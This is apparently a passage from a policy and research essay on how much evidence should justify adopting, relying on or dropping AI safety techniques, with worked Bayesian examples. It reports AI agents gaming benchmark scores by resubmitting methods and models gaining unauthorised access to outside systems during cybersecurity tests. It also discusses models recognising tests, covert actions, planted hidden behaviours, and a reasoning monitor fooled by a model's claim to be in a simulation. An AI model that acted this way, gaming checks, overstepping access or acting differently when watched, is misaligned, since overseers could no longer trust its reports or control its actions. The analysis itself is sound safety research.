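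Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The measure closest to outcome evidence would require developers to monitor and report how their systems are used and what effects they have. Of the seven jurisdictions the paper compared in February 2025, only the European Union had such a requirement.

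One of their main targets was an article in which 17 researchers called for evidence-based AI policy but asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. In a fuller statement in 2025, the same 17 and three colleagues acknowledged that industries had used uncertainty to block action, and said that governments should not sit idle while evidence was scarce. They wanted governments to encourage tests before release, require more disclosure, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

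They also recommended strengthening defences that would be worth having anyway. Fixing insecure software reduces cyberattacks whether or not the attackers use AI, so a government can pay for the fixes before it settles how dangerous AI is. This is the best reply to Casper and colleagues because it lets governments act early with less risk that the action will be useless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which followed Newsom's veto, also concluded that well-designed policy can speed up the production of evidence.

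The two camps therefore agree about most process rules and disagree mainly about substantive ones. Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of process rules, though, when they describe the extra paperwork from a registration rule as practically negligible next to the risks of AI. Even a small requirement can stay in force after experts stop supporting it, as forced password changes did. A process rule is easier to defend if officials can name a decision that the information it collects might change. Legislators could also give the rule an expiry date, so that someone has to check whether it produced anything useful.

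### What urgency can justify

Many arguments for AI safety techniques begin with the claim that there may be little time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examines one version, from an essay by Alex Flint. Flint argues that prudence requires precaution because highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, and competing companies are deploying AI without coordination. Even if all of this is true, none of it concerns a particular technique or settles how researchers should justify or check a claim that something is safe.

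Urgency makes a working safeguard more valuable, but it doesn't make any given safeguard more likely to work. It also applies equally to every candidate, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. The breast cancer patients who sued their insurers to cover high-dose chemotherapy urgently needed a better treatment, but high-dose chemotherapy turned out to be no better than standard treatment.

Hiscott (2025) writes in *Smokescreen* that if the best theories point to a risk, that should be enough to justify a thorough investigation. Theory can justify investigating a danger long before it justifies relying on a remedy. People who accept a theory about a danger often extend their confidence to a theory about the remedy, although the second theory needs its own support.

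Acting on the wrong theory can also do damage. In *AI as normal technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. People who think superintelligence is near will find this too slow, but even they have reason to prefer measures that would also help if their forecast were wrong.

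Urgency best supports steps that a company can reverse and that produce information while they are in place. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, it had no outcome evidence that the slowdown would prevent an attack. But the delay lasted only weeks, OpenAI could end it at any time, and the extra testing showed whether the concern was justified.

### Safeguards in layers

Developers often concede that no single technique is reliable and propose using several at once, which engineers call defence in depth. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and an action causes harm only if all three miss it. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.1% of dangerous actions get through (10% × 10% × 10%). If they all fail on the same actions, 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

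Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose that some trick defeats all three safeguards at once and accounts for a share s of dangerous actions. On the rest, each safeguard fails independently with probability q. The share that gets through is then:

s + (1 − s) × q³

If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and a shared weakness makes all three miss the same 1%, then each must miss about 9.1% of the rest. Even if those other misses are independent, about 1.07% of dangerous actions get past all three, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower this only to about 1.01%, and adding more could never bring it below 1%. When safeguards share a weakness, fixing it therefore stops more dangerous actions than adding another layer.

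In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether programs written independently also fail independently. Some engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and having the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as often as independence would predict.

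The students had worked separately, so copying did not explain the result. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different students made mistakes on the same ones. Voting could still have helped, because most of the inputs that caused a failure did so in only one program. But engineers who multiplied the failure rates together would have greatly overestimated how safe the combined system was.

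AI safeguards may share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which of seven conditions could make each of seven techniques fail. The conditions include models that pretend to share human goals early in training, models that collude with one another, and tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Dung and Mai judged that the same five conditions threaten preference training with human feedback, training with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Companies that combined these three cheap methods would therefore get less protection than they would from three methods with separate weaknesses.

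Six of the seven techniques depend on the model continuing to behave well outside its training. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals. Developers who adopted it would probably have to accept a less capable system than an ordinary model. The most promising pair in the analysis is debate with representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. According to the ratings, the only weakness they clearly share is poor generalisation from training.

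These ratings are themselves theoretical arguments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They rate debate as resistant to early deception partly because of formal results that assume more idealised conditions than those of real training. They also write that iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among several models, may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but in their table they rate it as safe from both. Counting conditions also gives a likely failure the same weight as a remote one. The analysis is more useful for suggesting which combinations to test than for showing that any of them is safe.

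Some direct evidence shows that safeguards can fail together. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard kinds of safety training, even combined, failed to remove a hidden behaviour from a model. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often one would arise by itself. The GPT-4o update is an example from a real product, since users' liking for flattery could mislead both the training and the A/B test meant to check it. Similarly, the EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but the same misleading photograph could fool both.

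Companies can test whether their safeguards fail together before a catastrophe occurs. They could plant 1,000 dangerous actions in a test and run every safeguard on all of them. If each of three safeguards missed 100 and their failures were independent, about one action would get past all three. If ten did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and engineers could study those ten for a common cause. The test would reveal only weaknesses that the planted actions exploit, so people who did not design the safeguards should choose the actions.

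## How much evidence should change the decision to use a technique

When a safety technique does worse than expected in a test, the people using it have to decide whether to keep it. They can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the result should lower their confidence in the technique. They can then weigh its benefits against its drawbacks to see whether the lower confidence should change what they do.

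### A null result in numbers

The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the technique works divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the technique works, divided by its probability if the technique does not.

In a hypothetical example, a developer is 60% confident that a technique works, which gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A study then detects no effect. If the technique does nothing, a study with a 5% false positive rate had a 95% chance of this null result. If the technique works, a study with 50% power had a 50% chance of it. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the odds to 0.79 and the developer's confidence to 44%. With 90% power, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or 0.11, and confidence falls to 14%.

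Suppose using the technique has a downside of 20 units and a benefit of 100 units if it works. The developer should keep using it as long as it has more than a 20% chance of working.

| Power of the study | Confidence after a null result | Expected gain from keeping the technique | Confidence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | +24 | 94% |
| 90% | 14% | −6 | 96% |

The developer should keep the technique if the first study finds no effect, but drop it if the second finds none. Positive results from the two studies are almost equally convincing, so low power mainly weakens the case for dropping a technique.

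The developer would keep the technique whatever the weaker study found, so for this decision alone that study is worth nothing. The stronger study raises the expected gain from 40 units to 42.8, so it is worth 2.8 units. Several weak studies can together change the decision, as a strong one can, if their errors are independent. For example, three null results from studies with 50% power would lower confidence to 18%, just below the threshold.

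Many real safety tests have less power than the weaker study. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur calculated that eight test suites had between 15% and 59% power to detect a halving of harmful answers from a starting rate of 1 in 100. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. If new safety training showed no detectable effect on AdvBench, which had 22.6% power, a developer who was initially 60% confident that the training halves harmful answers should still be about 55% confident.

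### When the technique might do harm

The calculation so far assumes that a technique either works or does nothing. Suppose instead that, before any study, the developer sees a 60% chance that it works, a 30% chance that it does nothing and a 10% chance that it does 200 units of harm. The expected gain from using it is then 60 − 20 − 20, or 20 units.

The effect of a null result now depends on which outcomes the study could detect. If it had 50% power to detect a benefit but could not report harm, a harmful technique would almost certainly have produced a null result. After a null result, the chance that the technique works falls to 44%, as before, but the chance that it does harm rises to 15%. The expected gain is then −5 units, so the developer should drop a technique that they would have kept under the simpler calculation.

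If the study also had 50% power to detect harm, detecting neither benefit nor harm is partly reassuring. The chance of harm falls to 8%, the chance of benefit is 47%, and the expected gain is about 11 units, so the developer should keep the technique. The investigators in the heart-rhythm drug trial planned to test only for benefit. Without the monitoring board's boundary for harm, they would have had a weaker basis for stopping the trial.

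### Starting beliefs and very large stakes

The 60% starting figure is fair to question. One could estimate the probability of each step in the theoretical argument and multiply them, but people will disagree about the steps. Applying the same rule correctly, an enthusiast who starts at 90% would still be 49% confident after the null result with 90% power, while a sceptic who starts at 20% would fall to 3%. After a second null result of the same kind, the enthusiast would be at 9% and should also give up the technique. Strong studies can therefore lead people to the same decision even if they never agree on a starting figure, but weak studies leave that disagreement unresolved.

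A very large possible benefit poses a harder problem. If a technique might prevent a catastrophic loss of 100,000 units, spending 20 units on it is justified whenever the chance that it works is above 0.02%. Three null results from tests with 90% power would leave the developer's confidence at about 0.17%, still well above that threshold. By this reasoning, hardly any evidence could justify dropping a safeguard against extinction that uses few resources.

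The argument is sound but incomplete, because it compares the technique only with doing nothing, and the money and staff could go to something else. If another technique costs the same and has a 30% chance of preventing the same catastrophe, a developer who can afford only one should choose it over one with a 14% chance, however large the catastrophe. A useless safeguard can also do harm by encouraging a company to take risks it would otherwise avoid, and that harm grows with the stakes too.

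### A good result with two explanations

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, studied training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. The trained models took fewer covert actions in tests, which is evidence that the training had some effect. But it might have made the models more honest or better at recognising tests, and either change would reduce covert actions while researchers were watching.

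A fall in covert actions may be weak evidence that the models became more honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a large fall had a 90% chance if the training made the models more honest and an 80% chance if it mainly taught them to recognise tests. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise their probability for honesty from 50% to 53%. A larger fall would not favour honesty unless it was more likely under that explanation than under test recognition.

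The researchers would learn more from a measurement for which the two explanations predict different results. They could look for covert actions in records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. If a similar fall there were 80% likely under greater honesty and 10% likely under test recognition, finding one would raise their confidence in greater honesty from 53% to 90%.

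*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that tests cannot separate two models that behave alike throughout them, even if the models differ elsewhere. In that extreme case, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the results provide no evidence about which model was tested. This holds whether a model deliberately behaves well for testers or has merely adapted to some feature that the tests share. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

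More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use, so the task alone could be a reasonable clue that the model is being tested. Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition of tests, but Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that doing so can itself weaken refusals.

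A favourable audit can miss how severe a model's faults are. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that the models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its earlier audits had found milder forms of both faults but gave no indication that they could be this severe.

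### Choosing methods by measured effect

Measured effects, more than arguments, determined which safety methods were kept in research Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and leaks of private information. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again. The researchers rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

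Most of the ideas still came from theory. The agents began with a survey of published research, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy built on one known technique. The choice of which version to keep then depended on the scores.

Picking the method with the highest score tends to exaggerate how good it is. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of so many noisy scores is biased upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points (an invented figure), the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers confirmed.

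The researchers kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect beyond the visible benchmarks, and each had an even chance of beating the untrained model, all ten would do so about once in 1,000 times. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

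Anthropic's study shows that agents can find useful methods cheaply, but it is much weaker evidence that they are better researchers than people. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. But this compares the agents' best method with an average human one. The agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The 28 human researchers in the full study also had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

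In another experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had to reject methods that made the model recognise tests more often, which guards against the second explanation in the covert-action study, as far as recognition can be measured. However, both percentages come from Petri, the auditing tool whose score the agent was trying to raise. The 65% is therefore less convincing than the results of the main experiments, where Petri was an independent check.

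Chen and colleagues call all the scores only proxies for how models would behave in real use. They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Their work is good evidence that measurement can identify methods that improve several proxies at once, but not that these methods reduce harm to users.

### Studies that developers could run

A good result is most informative when a technique that added nothing would be unlikely to produce it. Weak baselines make good results too easy to get. Google DeepMind's team learned more about sparse autoencoders by comparing them with linear probes than it could have by comparing them with guessing. The baseline for a new safeguard should be the best existing method of similar cost, tuned with as much time and data as the safeguard.

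Developers who use several safeguards can remove one at a time in a test environment and see how many more attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues similarly removed parts of their research system. Without the forum where agents posted findings, the proportion of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the survey of earlier research, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once and call the results suggestive. The two starting figures differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect, so if that difference is due to chance, the forum's effect could be too.

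Removing safeguards one at a time can also make two useful ones look useless. If a filter and a monitor stop the same attacks, those attacks get through only when both are removed. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, and five safeguards have only 32 combinations, including the one with no safeguards.

Developers can run a similar check on past incidents without a new attack. Anthropic tested whether its three main incidents would have been stopped by safeguards that were absent at the time. The filters from one of its released models would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the most serious incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Three cases were enough to expose this weakness in the monitor, but they are too few to show that the filters are reliable,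 since blocking all three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%.

Incident records can also provide outcome evidence over time if companies search for incidents the same way before and after a change. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed, then scanned roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. A company that searched harder after adding a safeguard might record more incidents even if the safeguard worked. To calculate a rate, companies also need to know how many tests or conversations the incidents came from.

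In a staggered rollout, a company eventually gives every group of users a new safeguard but randomly chooses which groups get it first. Each month, it can compare the groups that have the safeguard with those still waiting. If misuse falls in every group because the police arrest a gang of hackers, the company won't mistake that fall for an effect of the safeguard. Delaying the safeguard for some users is easier to defend when the company could not have introduced it everywhere at once. Attackers may move to accounts without the safeguard, which would make it look more effective than it is, so the company should also count total misuse.

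Randomised trials are possible for common harms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to an AI system and compare them with others. These trials measure how AI affects people's performance, behaviour or wellbeing, so the guidelines do not directly cover safety training or filters. Several would still apply to trials of those techniques, including keeping the model version fixed during the trial, checking whether people in the comparison group are using other AI systems, and assigning whole teams together when members influence one another. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

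The guidelines also replace the usual 5% false positive rate with 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. This makes a positive result more convincing, but a study designed for 80% power at the usual level has only about 50% at the stricter one, so a null result is much weaker evidence that a technique doesn't work. A developer who applied the stricter level without enlarging the study could keep a useless technique for longer. The guidelines partly address this by requiring estimates of the size of the effect, which contain more information than whether the result is significant.

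The rarer a harm is, the more users a trial needs. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users a year, a year-long trial would need about 470,000 users in each group to have 80% power to detect a halving of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could run that trial, but outside researchers could not. For a harm that affects 1 in 10 million users a year, each group would need about 470 million users, so even the largest companies would have to rely on tests of the earlier steps.

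### Deciding in advance when to stop

Developers can calculate before a study which result would end their use of a technique. In the first example, confidence has to fall from 60% to below 20%, which requires a likelihood ratio below one sixth. A single null result is strong enough only if the study's power is above about 84%. The developer could therefore announce that a null result from a study with 85% power will end the technique's use. If such a study is too expensive, the developer knows from the start that one null result will not be enough to end it.

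*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies similar reasoning to releasing a model. A regulator might consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and start with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a test without failures would have to be 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 requests and a safe one to half as many, this takes 915 prompts. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 10,000 and the safe one's is still half that, it takes about 92,000. The regulator can see before testing begins that the second case needs another kind of evidence.

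A stopping rule should name the measure, the size of the study and the result that would trigger it. It should also say what will replace the technique, because managers are more likely to ignore a rule that leaves them with no protection. A company may have good reasons to depart from its rule if circumstances change. Publishing the rule forces the company to state those reasons openly, instead of quietly deciding that the study was flawed.

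### Evidence for five kinds of decision

The 20% threshold applies only to deciding whether to keep using a technique as an extra safeguard. Decisions to fund, mandate, rely on or withdraw the same technique have different consequences, so they need different evidence.

| Decision | Cost of a mistaken yes | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research | Money and researchers' time | A plausible mechanism and a study whose result could change the plan |
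| Deploy as an extra safeguard | Running costs and side effects | Better proxy results than a strong baseline, and a search for harm |
| Mandate by law | Costs for many organisations, possibly for years | Outcome data from several settings, or a cheap rule that expires |
| Rely on it to permit a risk | The harm it was supposed to prevent | Outcome data, or several kinds of evidence unlikely to fail together |
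| Withdraw | Any protection it was giving | A null result with high power, credible signs of harm, or a better alternative |

Funding research on a technique requires the least evidence. If a project costs 2 units and could produce a benefit of 100, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify funding it. Weak results therefore rarely justify ending all research on a technique, though they can justify moving most of the money elsewhere.

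Legislators need evidence from more than one setting because a mandate applies to organisations that differ from those in the original study. A monitor that works for a company with a large security team may be useless in a small hospital. Legislators also have to consider whether the mandate would stop organisations from adopting a better technique.

Relying on a technique means accepting a risk because the technique is in place, for example by releasing a dangerous model because a monitor should catch misuse. Suppose the release brings 100 units of benefit if the monitor works and 900 units of harm if it fails. A company should then release the model only if the monitor has more than a 90% chance of working. If the chance is 44%, the company has good reason to run the monitor but not to release the model because of it. Much of the danger in adopting techniques on theory comes from treating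 the decision to use a technique and the decision to rely on it as one.

Companies often cite many studies to justify relying on a technique, but those studies can share a mistake. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers may become overconfident by treating such studies as independent. Suppose ten studies all favour a technique. Each was certain to do so if the technique works, and had a 50% chance if it doesn't. If the studies are independent, they multiply the odds that the technique works by 1,024, raising confidence from 60% to 99.9%. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that would have made all ten favourable anyway, they multiply the odds by only about 10, raising confidence to 94%. Another ten studies based on the same assumption would hardly raise it further.

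A different kind of evidence helps more. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven kinds, including tests, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, formal proofs and records from operation. It also asks for evidence that safeguards stay effective over time, which a single test before release cannot provide. Current practice falls well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for not proving in advance that its safeguards would be sufficient at the most dangerous levels. Under that framework, an internal group would judge this later.

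Withdrawing a technique should not require more evidence than adopting it did, except for what is needed to justify the expense and effort of switching. Managers who expect blame will usually demand more. A company can reduce the risk by removing the technique in stages, starting with randomly chosen groups, and watching for a rise in harm. It also has to revisit every decision that relied on the technique. If it released a model because of a monitor that turns out not to work, switching off the monitor saves money but leaves the model's users and everyone else as exposed to harm as before.
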